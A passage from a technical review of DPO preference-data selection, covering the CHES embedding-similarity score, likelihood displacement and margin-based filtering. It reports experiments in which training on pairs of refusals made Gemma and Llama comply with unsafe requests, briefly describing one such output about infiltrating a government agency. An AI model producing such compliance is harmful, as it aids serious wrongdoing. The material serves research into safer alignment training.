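with α⁻ₖ,ₖ′ = ⟨ε⁺ₖ, ε⁻ₖ′⟩ and α⁺ₖ,ₖ′ = ⟨ε⁺ₖ, ε⁺ₖ′⟩. The factor w is positive, and R collects the terms that depend on the token unembeddings. The sum with the minus sign compares the chosen response with the rejected one, and the sum with the plus sign compares the chosen response with itself.

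The coefficients lie between −2 and 2. Similar embeddings make the chosen response less likely when the coefficient is positive and more likely when it is negative. Suppose that at some position in both responses the model gives "help" and "assist" a probability of 0.5 each. If both responses continue with "help", both errors are (0.5, −0.5) and the coefficient is 0.5. If the rejected response continues with "assist" instead, its error is (−0.5, 0.5) and the coefficient is −0.5. If the model is already certain of the next word, its error is zero and the position has no effect.

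Razin and colleagues measured these coefficients for three models on two datasets and found that, on average, over 69% were positive. They then set all of them to one. This allows the embeddings of each response to be added up first. Writing H⁺ and H⁻ for the two totals, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2, \qquad H^+ = \sum_k h^+_k,\quad H^- = \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'}$$

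A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The simplification is bold, because nearly a third of the coefficients have the opposite sign and because it counts a position where the model is certain as much as one where it is badly wrong. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative coefficients are not negligible, and justify the simplification by how well the score works in experiments.

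### What the derivation leaves out

The theory treats hidden embeddings as free parameters, so it misses a source of overlap. In a real network, all embeddings come from the same layers, so a change that affects the embedding after "I cannot" also affects the one after "I can't". The theory also describes a single instant of training, so a score computed before training describes the first updates better than the last ones.

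The score also omits R, which contains both terms that raise the chosen response's probability and terms that lower it. Zero is therefore not a meaningful threshold, and a pair with a slightly positive score may still raise the probability of its chosen response. The score can only rank pairs from less to more risky.

### A worked example, and the effect of length

Suppose hidden embeddings have two dimensions, and the average embedding over a response's tokens is (2, 1) for refusal A, (2.2, 0.9) for refusal B and (0.5, 2) for a harmful answer. With these averages in place of totals, the score for choosing A over B is (2 × 2.2 + 1 × 0.9) − (2² + 1²) = 5.3 − 5 = 0.3. The score for choosing A over the harmful answer is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2) − 5 = −2. As intended, the pair of two refusals scores higher than the pair of a refusal and a harmful answer.

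The original score uses totals, so it also depends on the number of tokens. If A has 10 tokens and B has 20, their totals are (20, 10) and (44, 18). The score is then 1,060 − 500 = 560 when A is preferred and 1,060 − 2,260 = −1,200 when B is preferred. The table also includes a 20-token harmful answer and an exact copy of A.

| Chosen | Rejected | Score from averages | Score from totals |
|---|---|---|---|
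| Refusal A (10 tokens) | Refusal B (20 tokens) | 0.3 | 560 |
| Refusal B (20 tokens) | Refusal A (10 tokens) | −0.35 | −1,200 |
| Refusal A (10 tokens) | Harmful answer (20 tokens) | −2 | 100 |
| Refusal A (10 tokens) | Copy of refusal A (10 tokens) | 0 | 0 |

A filter that used totals and kept the lowest scores would favor the pair that prefers refusal B to refusal A over the pair that prefers refusal A to the harmful answer. The problem grows with the length of the harmful answer. If that answer were 400 tokens long, the second pair would score 11,500, so the filter would discard the comparison that teaches the model to refuse.

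The table also shows that CHES differs from an ordinary similarity measure. It depends on which response is labeled "chosen", and a copy of A scores lower than B does. The score is positive when the rejected embedding extends further in the direction of the chosen embedding than the chosen embedding does. Near-copies score close to zero, which may be one reason edit distance predicts displacement poorly.

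Real models show the same length effect because almost all their hidden embeddings point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat comparisons, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings of different responses were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to add to the score. In one of Llama-3-8B's ten highest-scoring pairs, the prompt is an arithmetic problem about birdhouses, and the chosen response has 210 tokens while the rejected one has 425. In one of the ten lowest-scoring pairs, the prompt is a request for a crab bisque recipe. The chosen response has 508 tokens, while the rejected one has 16 and contains no recipe.

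To keep a filter from selecting pairs by length, Razin and colleagues divide each total by the number of tokens in its response:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}_x(y^+, y^-) = \frac{\langle H^+, H^-\rangle}{|y^+|\,|y^-|} - \frac{\|H^+\|^2}{|y^+|^2}$$

The table lists this as the score from averages. It is better suited to choosing data but less faithful to the derivation, in which a long rejected response pushes on the model more than a short one.

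### The percentile experiment

To test whether the score predicts displacement, Razin and colleagues calculated it for 5,000 randomly chosen UltraFeedback pairs and for the 9,691 human-labelled pairs in AlpacaFarm, another dataset of general instructions. They used OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. After ranking the pairs by score, they took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the bottom, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the top. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset for one pass (16 updates at a batch size of 32), with β = 0.1. They then measured the change in the average log-probability of the subset's chosen responses, averaged over three runs.

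On UltraFeedback, the subsets fell in exactly the predicted order for every model tested. Subsets with higher scores lost more log-probability, and those with low scores gained. A score unrelated to displacement would put five subsets in the right order once in 120 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the agreement across models. The researchers report similar results on AlpacaFarm, with IPO in place of DPO, and with learning rates five times higher and half as high.

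The same procedure with edit distance and with last-embedding similarity produced no such pattern. At almost every percentile of either measure, the chosen responses became more likely, and the few decreases were small. Subsets chosen by these measures presumably mixed pairs with high and low CHES scores, whose effects offset each other. Displacement in such brief training therefore seems to come mainly from the pairs with the highest CHES scores.

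Length may confound the result. The experiment used the original score, which is not normalised for length, and the highest-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected responses. Counting how many more tokens the rejected response has than the chosen one might have ranked the subsets nearly as well, but Razin and colleagues did not compare the score with this count. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the original score but only indirect evidence for the length-normalised version, which they used to filter safety data. It also measured log-probabilities on general requests, so it did not test whether high-scoring pairs make a model more willing to answer dangerous ones.

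### Scoring a dataset

A developer can turn the length-normalised score into a filter in five steps:

1. Take the model exactly as it will be when DPO starts.
2. For each pair, run the prompt with the chosen response through the model, then the prompt with the rejected response. Record the last-layer hidden embedding at every position from which the model predicts a response token.
3. Average the recorded embeddings separately for each response.
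4. Take the inner product of the two averages and subtract the squared length of the chosen one.
5. Sort the pairs by this number and keep those with the lowest scores.

Computing this measure takes one forward pass over the dataset, without computing gradients, training a separate judge or generating text. Adding up each response's embeddings first also reduces the arithmetic. For two 200-token responses, the chosen–rejected sum then takes one inner product instead of the 40,000 needed to compare every pair of token positions. The developer still has to find a suitable cutoff by trial, since zero is not a natural threshold.

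Similarity scores computed with one model do not apply to another. Each model has its own hidden embeddings, often with a different number of dimensions, so two refusals that one model represents almost identically may be further apart in another. Training also changes a model's embeddings, so a developer who runs DPO in several rounds should recompute the scores before each round, even if the pairs stay the same.

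Some researchers find difficult pairs using measures that take less computation or are more familiar. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the gap between the ratings that come with many preference datasets, partly because model-dependent measures take more computation. They suggest that pairs with small rating gaps may cause displacement because their responses are nearly identical and differ only in small ways. But a rating gap measures how much two responses differ in quality, not how similar they are. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* identifies pairs whose responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model. This measure depends on the model, but a refusal and a harmful answer can both have a log-probability of −40 without having similar embeddings. Neither rating gaps nor likelihood gaps measure the overlap that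 CHES was designed to estimate.

### Keeping the prediction errors

The more recent *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) restores the coefficients that Razin and colleagues set to one. It scores one token's influence on another by multiplying the similarity of their prediction errors by the similarity of their hidden embeddings. This product is an approximation, used because exact inner products between gradients are often intractable for large models.

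Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, apply the idea to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and rewards the better ones. Their score compares all the correct answers with all the incorrect ones. With one correct and one incorrect answer, it reduces to the two sums in Razin and colleagues' formula, with the same coefficients. The score can also be split into one score for each token of an incorrect answer. Their method, NTHR, uses these token scores to reduce the penalty on the most damaging tokens while keeping the rest of the answer in training.

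Deng and colleagues studied the problem on mathematics questions. They reset the model before each question, made a single update and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answers. For some questions it fell or barely rose. The smallest changes occurred where an incorrect answer was nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format, which fits the idea that similarity causes the problem. When they removed the push against incorrect answers, the log-probability of many correct answers rose several times as much. But Qwen-Math-1.5B, trained fully in this way, performed 1.3% worse on average than with ordinary GRPO. Incorrect answers evidently carry useful information even when they cause some displacement, which supports the researchers' objection that discarding whole examples wastes data. Their tests covered mathematical reasoning in models of up to 3 billion parameters,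 so it is unclear how much useful information would be lost by discarding examples from a refusal dataset.

Keeping the coefficients makes the score more demanding to compute. In the formulas in *GAW-PO* (2026) and *ResRL* (2026), each token's contribution involves an error vector as long as the vocabulary. *ResRL* explains that the totals can still be computed first, but each total is then a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 dimensions, that is about 524 million numbers, compared with 4,096 for CHES. NTHR reduces the computation by using a smaller vocabulary for each prompt.

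The coefficients also introduce a new imbalance, because the size of a prediction error depends on how surprising the token was. The absolute values of the error's entries add up to 2(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gave the actual token. That is 0.02 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 1.6 for one with a probability of 0.2, so the surprising token counts 80 times as much. *GAW-PO*, which scores each rejected token by how well its gradient aligns with the chosen response, rescales the errors of the chosen tokens to the same size so that a few surprising tokens don't dominate the comparison. CHES avoids this imbalance by ignoring the errors, but it also loses information about whether they point in the same direction.

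### Interference from other pairs

All these scores are calculated one prompt at a time. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that displacement may instead arise from interactions between training examples. In its experiments, one DPO step on a single example made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. Responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, while the probability of unrelated ones hardly changed. The paper proposes that such spillover from many examples can add up and lower the probability of a chosen response elsewhere in the dataset.

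Spillover cannot be the whole cause, because Razin and colleagues produced displacement by training on a single prompt, and Deng and colleagues found it after one update on a single question. The successful single-example step is consistent with these results, since low-scoring pairs should raise the probability of their chosen responses. But spillover can make displacement worse. In Razin and colleagues' analysis of one-word responses, the effect of one pair on another is proportional to the inner product of the hidden embeddings of their two prompts, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the responses. CHES contains no such term, so two pairs with low scores can still work against each other, for example when "I can't help with that" is the chosen response to a dangerous prompt and the rejected response to a harmless prompt that the model represents similarly.

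## Filtering similar pairs in refusal training

A fall in the probability of a recipe or an arithmetic answer does little harm if the model's new answer is just as good. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts, to test whether similar pairs make a model comply with dangerous requests and whether removing those pairs prevents this. They included no data on helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety could not explain a drop in refusals.

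### Building the pairs

The models were Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both of which already refused most unsafe prompts. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark whose base version has 450 unsafe requests. The researchers removed 15 that lacked the human-labelled responses they needed for one of their comparisons. They then built a separate dataset for each model:

1. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the model itself, at temperature 1 and with at most 512 tokens each.
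2. The benchmark's own judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal.
3. If one response was a refusal and the other was not, they marked the refusal as chosen.
4. If both were refusals or both were non-refusals, PairRM, a general reward model, picked the chosen one.
5. They put 85% of the examples in a training set and 15% in a test set.

This gave about 370 training pairs and 65 test prompts per model. Training was one pass over the pairs at a batch size of 32, or about 12 updates, with β = 0.1. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, the largest of five candidates at which the loss ended below its starting value. To measure refusal rates, the researchers sampled new responses at temperature 0.7 and had the same judge label them.

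Developers often build pairs this way to improve a model that is already fairly safe, which tends to produce pairs of refusals. If a model refuses a prompt with probability q, exactly one of two sampled responses is a refusal with probability 2q(1 − q). That is 50% for a prompt the model refuses half the time, but under 10% for one it refuses 95% of the time. In the SORRY-Bench datasets, over 70% of the prompts produced two refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like the single-token training on "No" over "Never".

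### Fewer refusals after training to refuse

On the training prompts, standard DPO lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. Out of about 370 prompts, Gemma refused about 95 fewer and Llama about 150 fewer. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts, so the damage extended to requests outside the training data.

In one example, Gemma was asked for the steps a terrorist organisation could take to infiltrate a government agency. Both sampled responses declined. The chosen one explained that an outline would promote violence, and the rejected one refused to give guidance on terrorist organisations or illegal activities. After DPO, the model answered the same prompt with a list of steps under headings, beginning with recruitment and training. Neither response contained any such content, so the model could not have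 learned to comply by imitating the chosen one.

When the researchers chose at random between responses of the same type, instead of using PairRM, they got similar results. A PairRM bias towards softer or more accommodating refusals, which could teach the model to be more willing to comply, therefore does not explain the result either. Better labels for these pairs would probably not have prevented the damage.

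### Three alternatives to standard DPO

Razin and colleagues compared standard DPO on the full dataset with three other treatments.

One run used the full dataset but added an SFT term, a loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. The researchers tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and kept the one that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts, which was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma.

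The **gold pairs** run replaced the self-generated responses with those included in SORRY-Bench. Various models had written these responses, and human raters had labelled them. For each prompt, the researchers randomly picked a refusal as the chosen response and a non-refusal as the rejected one.

The filtered-pairs run kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, about 18 pairs per model.

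All three prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. The paper's text gives exact refusal rates only for standard DPO and shows the others in a chart. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs, or about 55, gave results similar to keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more. Filtering also reduced the damage when they used IPO instead of DPO.

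The changes in the chosen responses' log-probabilities follow a different order. The table gives the average change over the training set and the standard deviation across three runs.

| Treatment | Gemma-2B-IT, DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | Gemma-2B-IT, IPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | −59.2 ± 5.3 | −48.1 ± 22.1 | −73.4 ± 11.5 | −65.9 ± 18.5 |
| Full dataset with SFT term | +20.2 ± 2.4 | +28.6 ± 0.3 | +10.1 ± 3.7 | +20.3 ± 3.1 |
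| Gold pairs | +54.6 ± 3.2 | +24.9 ± 3.0 | +27.4 ± 6.6 | +26.2 ± 3.5 |
| Filtered pairs | −45.7 ± 2.5 | −27.7 ± 2.7 | −45.9 ± 1.1 | −29.2 ± 3.1 |

Filtering did not stop likelihood displacement. DPO on the filtered data still lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses, by 77% as much as DPO on the full dataset for Gemma and 58% as much for Llama. The difference for Llama is uncertain because its full-data runs varied widely. Yet the models trained on filtered data refused more often than before training, so the lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals, which makes the displacement benign. The experiment therefore supports using CHES filtering to prevent harmful displacement, even though the score was derived to predict displacement of any kind.

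A developer who tracked only the log-probabilities of the chosen responses would have misjudged these runs. By that measure, the filtered run looked almost as bad as standard DPO, and the run with the SFT term looked much better than the filtered run, even though the SFT run produced fewer refusals.

### Why the SFT term helped less

The SFT term does what its designers intended, which is to keep the chosen response from losing probability. If λ is its coefficient, and g⁺ and g⁻ are again the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, then training on a single pair changes the chosen log-probability at the rate

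$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi_\theta(y^+|x) = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\right] + \lambda\|g^+\|^2$$

The added part is never negative. At the start of training with β = 0.1, the factor in front of the brackets is 0.05. Without the added part, the chosen response loses probability when the overlap ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². With it, the overlap must exceed 3 times ‖g⁺‖² for λ = 0.1 and 21 times ‖g⁺‖² for λ = 1. As the margin m grows, the DPO part shrinks, so the relative weight of the SFT term increases.

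But the SFT term raises the probability of every chosen response, and this dataset included pairs in which both samples complied with the prompt. In those pairs, the term reinforced a compliant answer. This may be why it preserved the model's existing refusals but added fewer new ones than filtering did.

Pairs with two non-refusals were probably common. Llama refused 74.4% of the time when tested, and over 70% of its pairs had two refusals. If it refused about as often when the researchers sampled the pairs, then 21% to 26% of the pairs had two non-refusals. This estimate is rough because the test and the pairs used different sampling temperatures. A developer could remove these pairs and keep the SFT term for the rest, but Razin and colleagues did not report this combination. Their comparison therefore shows that filtering beat an SFT term applied to every chosen response, but not how well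 the term works when all the chosen responses are refusals.

The comparison was otherwise fair to the SFT term. The researchers used the same learning rate for both treatments and chose the SFT coefficient based on its effect on the refusal rate they were measuring.

### Why the gold pairs worked

The gold pairs clearly contrasted refusing with complying for every prompt, and the chosen responses gained probability. This fits the view that distinct responses make DPO safer, but the gold runs also differed from standard DPO in other ways. Other models wrote the gold responses, whereas a model's own samples are usually fairly typical of what it would write. Many of the chosen responses may therefore have started with a low probability under Gemma or Llama, which left more room for an increase.

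The researchers also tuned the learning rate separately for the gold pairs. They chose 1 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the rate for the other runs, because higher rates failed their test for stable training. A lower rate usually changes a model less, and they do not report refusal rates for standard DPO at 1 × 10⁻⁶, so the better result with gold pairs could come partly from the lower rate. The filtered runs do not have this problem because they used the same rate as the full dataset.

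### Same-type pairs

In Llama's dataset, same-type pairs (two refusals or two non-refusals) tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one response of each type. Two refusals often begin alike and give similar reasons, so the model produces similar hidden embeddings for them. The same reasoning applies to two sets of instructions for the same task. A refusal and a set of instructions diverge early, so their average hidden embeddings end up further apart.

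To check that same-type pairs caused the damage, Razin and colleagues trained both models separately on only the pairs of refusals and only the pairs of non-refusals. In every case, the chosen responses became less likely and the refusal rate dropped, as it had on the full dataset.

The result for pairs of refusals is the more surprising one, because every response in that training set was a refusal, so no pair favored a harmful answer over a safe one. The damage must have come from how training on these comparisons changed the model's parameters, which is the problem the CHES score was designed to detect.

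In the pairs of non-refusals, the responses are similar and the chosen one is a compliant answer, so these are also mislabelled safety pairs whenever that answer is harmful. The model did not simply learn to repeat the chosen answers, because they became less likely after training. Refusals may have fallen because the model learned a general tendency to comply, or because the lost probability went to other compliant answers. Either way, a filter that checks whether the chosen response is safe would already remove most of these pairs. CHES filtering adds most among the pairs of refusals, which such a filter would keep.

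### Less data or better data

The filtered dataset was 20 times smaller than the original, so the model also trained for less time. If the filtered run lasted one pass, as the general settings specify, its 18 pairs fit in one batch of 32 and produced only one update, compared with about 12 on the full dataset. Fewer updates tend to change a model less, which gives it less opportunity to lose its refusals.

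The 15% cutoff has the same problem. Keeping 15% of the pairs means two updates, and keeping more means both more updates and more similar pairs. Either could explain why the damage returns above 15%.

A run on a random 5% of the pairs would have separated them, but Razin and colleagues do not report one. Other results in the experiment still count against the idea that less training explains everything:

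- Refusal rates rose after filtering. If the filtered model had merely changed too little to suffer damage, its refusal rate should have stayed about where it was.
- The filtered model changed a good deal. Its chosen responses lost more than half as much log-probability as they did in the full run.
- Small datasets could also do damage. Fewer than 30% of the prompts produced two non-refusals, so training on those pairs alone used at most 110 pairs and four updates, and the refusal rate still dropped.

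The last point is weaker than it looks, because 110 pairs is still six times as many as 18 and those pairs had compliant answers on the chosen side. But the results together make it likely that the choice of pairs mattered as well as their number. The full dataset contained every pair in the filtered one, and the model refused less often only when the other pairs were present. It remains uncertain how much of the benefit would remain if the filtered model trained for as many updates as the unfiltered one.

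### CHES or a simpler rule

The judge had already labelled every response as a refusal or a non-refusal, so the researchers could have dropped every pair of two refusals or two non-refusals without computing any embeddings. This rule would have removed the pairs they identified as the cause, and it would have been easier to explain and to apply to a new model. They do not report a run with it, so the experiment shows that CHES filtering works but not that a developer needs CHES to get the benefit.

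The two filters would have kept somewhat different pairs. By the same rough estimate as before, fewer than 9% of Llama's pairs, or fewer than about 33, had one response of each type. The 15% filter kept about 55 pairs, so at least 20 of them would have been same-type pairs, and training on them did no visible damage. If the estimate is right, a small number of low-scoring same-type pairs is tolerable. But the estimate depends heavily on the sampling temperature. If Llama's refusal rate was three points higher in the paired responses than in the test, the upper limit rises from 9% to 15% and the conclusion no longer follows.

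CHES could have an advantage in datasets where response types are hard to judge. A response that begins with a warning and then gives partial instructions does not fit neatly into either category, and two such responses may be close together or far apart in the model's representation. CHES can also rank the pairs left after a developer drops those of the same type. The SORRY-Bench experiment does not test either use.

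Both filters discard most of the generated pairs. A developer who wants 1,000 pairs must start with 20,000 at a 5% cutoff, or about 6,700 at a 15% cutoff. The share of useful pairs is also likely to shrink as the model becomes safer, since a model that nearly always refuses rarely produces a contrasting answer. If a developer runs several rounds of DPO on self-generated responses, each successful round would make this problem worse.

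### What the refusal rate leaves out

Razin and colleagues measured only refusals, so a filtered model that declined every request, including harmless ones, would have scored 100%. They did not report how the filtered models answered ordinary questions or harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, so it is unknown how much helpfulness the models lost by refusing more. The loss could be substantial in a model trained solely to refuse.

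Some of the new non-refusals may also have been confused or repetitive rather than harmful. The researchers' examples include detailed compliance with dangerous requests, so at least part of the drop in refusals came from harmful responses, but the refusal rates do not measure how much. The judge's errors add to the uncertainty, because it both labelled the training pairs and scored the trained models.

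Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO always has this effect. They note that developers have used it successfully to improve general instruction following, where displacement may often be benign, and they call for more work on when displacement is catastrophic. Their evidence on refusals comes from two models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, a few hundred prompts, and the highest learning rate that kept training stable. The damage is most likely to recur when a model already refuses most unsafe prompts and the dataset is built from its own responses, because many of the training pairs then consist of two refusals.

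## Dropping pairs with small score margins

If a reward model scores two refusals almost equally, the one with the slightly higher score is still labeled as preferred, and DPO initially gives that pair the same weight as a pair containing a refusal and a harmful answer. One remedy is to drop every pair whose margin falls below a cutoff. Several methods do roughly this, while others deliberately keep the pairs with the smallest margins, and researchers report better models with both approaches. The approaches conflict partly because "margin" can refer to a property of the two responses or of the model being trained on them.

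### The quantities called "margin"

The score margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, according to an outside judge or reward model. It depends only on the two texts and the judge, so it is the same for every model trained on the pair. The implicit reward margin m depends on the model. It starts at zero for every pair and grows as DPO makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The held-out DPO loss is the usual loss, −log σ(m), on a pair the model did not train on. It is low if what the model learned from other pairs carries over to this one.

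Suppose the chosen response refuses to write a phishing email and the rejected one writes it, and a safety judge gives the refusal 5 out of 5 and the email 1. The table shows this pair under three models, with a pair of refusals for comparison. The numbers are invented, except for the zero at the start of training and the losses, which are calculated from m.

| Pair | Model | Score margin | Implicit reward margin | Held-out DPO loss |
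|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal over phishing email | Before DPO | 4 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Refusal over phishing email | After DPO on data that favours refusing | 4 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Refusal over phishing email | After DPO on data that favours complying | 4 | −2 | 2.13 |
| Courteous refusal over curt refusal | After DPO on data that favours courtesy | 0 | 2 | 0.13 |

Within one model, a larger implicit reward margin always means a lower loss, so ranking pairs by held-out loss reverses their order by implicit reward margin. A ranking by score margin can be completely different. For example, in a model that has learned to comply, the phishing pair has a large score margin but a negative implicit reward margin.

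The score margin also depends on the judge. A judge that scores helpfulness might rate the phishing email above the refusal, which would make the margin negative. A developer who filters safety data with a general reward model could therefore delete the pairs that matter most for safety.

### How often a small gap produces a wrong label

The argument for dropping pairs with small score margins relies on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. Under this model, if the better response's reward is higher by Δ, the rater marks the worse one as chosen with probability σ(−Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(Δ)).

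| Reward gap Δ | Share of wrong labels | Correct minus wrong labels, per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 24 |
| 1 | 27% | 46 |
| 2 | 12% | 76 |
| 4 | 2% | 96 |

At the start of DPO, wrong labels cancel correct ones when the pairs train similar behavior. A hundred pairs with a score margin of 0.2 then push the model in the right direction about as strongly as ten correctly labelled pairs, but take ten times as much computation.

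A model trained with DPO can learn a strong preference from a pair whose label was nearly random. DPO's derivation allows for this noise by assuming Bradley–Terry raters. If many raters labelled the same pair, the average loss would be lowest where m equals Δ, so the model would correctly learn a weak preference from a gap of 0.2. But preference datasets often have only one label per pair, and the loss on that label keeps falling as m grows. Similar pairs with opposite labels would limit m, if the dataset contains enough of them.

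Some methods address this by using the size of the gap in training. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes RPO, a method Nvidia researchers introduced in 2024. RPO trains the implicit reward margin using the size of the gap between a separate reward model's scores. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which treats each label as a random draw, proposes other methods that use ratings alongside labels. Such methods let a developer keep a pair with a small gap without teaching the model a strong preference.

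The percentages in the table apply only to scores on the Bradley–Terry scale. A gap of 0.2 between toxicity scores that run from 0 to 1, or of one point on a judge's five-point scale, has no fixed error rate. To find the error rate on another scale, a developer could have people relabel a sample of pairs at each score margin and count how often they disagree with the original label.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues calculated score margins for five public DPO datasets with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In four of them, the chosen response received the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a code dataset, where mistakes such as syntax errors are easier to recognise. Some of the disagreements may involve neither a reward model error nor a careless label, because under the Bradley–Terry model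 even a perfect reward model would disagree with individual raters on 27% of pairs with a score margin of 1.

A filter therefore has to consider the sign of the margin. A rule that drops only margins close to zero would keep a pair with a score margin of −3, even though its label is probably wrong. Djuhera and colleagues also found that filtering by reward-model scores alone was insufficient, so they selected for prompt quality and task type as well when they assembled their dataset, UltraMix. It is 30% smaller than the best of the five datasets, and models trained on it scored higher on key benchmarks, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the score margins.

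### Methods that drop the hardest pairs

Selective DPO, the method in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), ranks pairs by their held-out loss and trains on the half selected as suited to the model's capacity, leaving out the most difficult examples. It clearly outperformed the other alignment methods it was compared with on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, three tests of chat quality.

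The researchers also checked whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled. They swapped the two responses in the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, which should have helped considerably if most of those labels were inverted. The improvement was marginal, and they concluded that difficult examples are not necessarily errors. The pairs may be too hard for the model, but their labels could also be close to random, because if 45% of the labels are wrong, swapping all of them leaves 55% wrong.

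Larger models benefited more from the difficult examples. This suggests that the right cutoff depends on the model, and that a developer who reuses a filtered dataset for a larger model may leave out useful pairs.

*Less is More* (2025) combines score margins from external reward models with implicit reward margins into a single probability that the chosen response is better, and selects pairs by that probability. A filter that used only external scores could catch an unreliable label before training, but it would not measure how difficult a pair is for the particular model.

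*Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAPPO, which filters out the hardest and most ambiguous pairs within the loss itself. The researchers argue that if the reference model is poorly aligned with human preferences, ambiguous pairs can dominate the gradient and make the trained model generalise worse. RAPPO takes only a few extra lines of code, and developers can add it to other DPO-type algorithms.

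### A method that keeps them

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, select the pairs with the lowest implicit reward margins and train a target model on them. They compute the margins with a separate model, the selector, by comparing it before and after preference training.

In tests on four preference datasets, covering both reward model training and DPO, training on the 10% of the data that the method selected did better than training on the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases. The method also outperformed five other selection methods. Keeping 10% to 15% of the data worked best.

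Qi and colleagues base their argument on the weight σ(−m) in the DPO gradient, where m is the margin. Among pairs with a margin of zero or more, the weight is highest at zero, where the model scores both responses equally, so the model should learn the most from those pairs. But the method ranks pairs by signed margin and selects negative margins before those near zero. A negative margin means that the selector scores the rejected response above the chosen one, and Qi and colleagues themselves call such margins undesirable because they indicate an inverted preference. On data with many inverted safety labels, a selector that has learned to refuse would give the mislabeled pairs the lowest margins, so the method would concentrate them in the training set.

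The gradient argument also applies more directly to the selector than to the target model. When DPO starts on the target model, every pair has the same weight, whatever the selector's margin. The selector can predict which pairs will keep a high weight later in training only if the two models learn in similar ways. The benchmark results may still be sound, but the gradient argument does not fully explain them.

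### Evidence for the middle of the range

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much training on each pair would help a model on other preference data. They took the inner product of the pair's gradient and the average gradient on a validation set. A high value means that training on the pair should reduce the validation loss.

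They trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B with supervised fine-tuning, then with five passes of DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After each pass, they ranked the training pairs by their influence on 3,000 validation pairs and split the ranking into thirds. They continued DPO separately on each third and tested the resulting models on 300 further pairs.

Training on the third of pairs with the lowest influence raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero, meaning the model preferred the rejected responses on average. Training on the highest third kept increasing the average margin, but the test loss fell and then rose. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which a few pairs gained very large margins while the margins of many others shrank. Only training on the middle third steadily improved both the test loss and the average margin.

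Calculating the influence of these pairs took almost ten hours for the Llama model on one H100 GPU. As a faster substitute, the researchers combined the implicit reward margin with the difference between a pair's loss in the current model and its loss in a second model trained on the validation data. This took about five minutes. The implicit reward margin is a useful but imperfect guide to influence, with a correlation of 0.67 in the Llama model. Across several model families, training on the 50% to 64% of pairs selected by the combined measure improved the average win rate by 13.58% over training on all the data.

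### Where the methods conflict

Selective DPO conflicts with Qi and colleagues' method. Selective DPO drops the pairs with the highest held-out loss, while Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the lowest implicit reward margin, and for any one model these are the same pairs. If both methods ranked a dataset with the same model, the easiest half, which Selective DPO keeps, would share no pairs with the hardest tenth, which Qi and colleagues keep.

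Both could still improve on the full dataset, because they chose pairs with different models and trained on different data. Zhang and colleagues found that a pair that benefits one model can harm another, so neither end of the ranking needs to be best for every model. Their results for the lowest third are only indirect evidence against preferring the smallest margins, because they split the pairs by influence rather than by margin and used the model being trained rather than a separate selector. Their experiment also used models of about 1 billion parameters or less, while the Selective DPO results suggest that larger models can make better use of hard pairs.

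Filtering by score margin does not conflict with selecting small implicit reward margins, because a pair can pass both tests.

| | Large implicit reward margin | Small or negative implicit reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| Large score margin | Clear label that the model has learned | Clear label that the model has not learned |
| Small score margin | Doubtful label that the model has learned | Doubtful label that the model has not learned |

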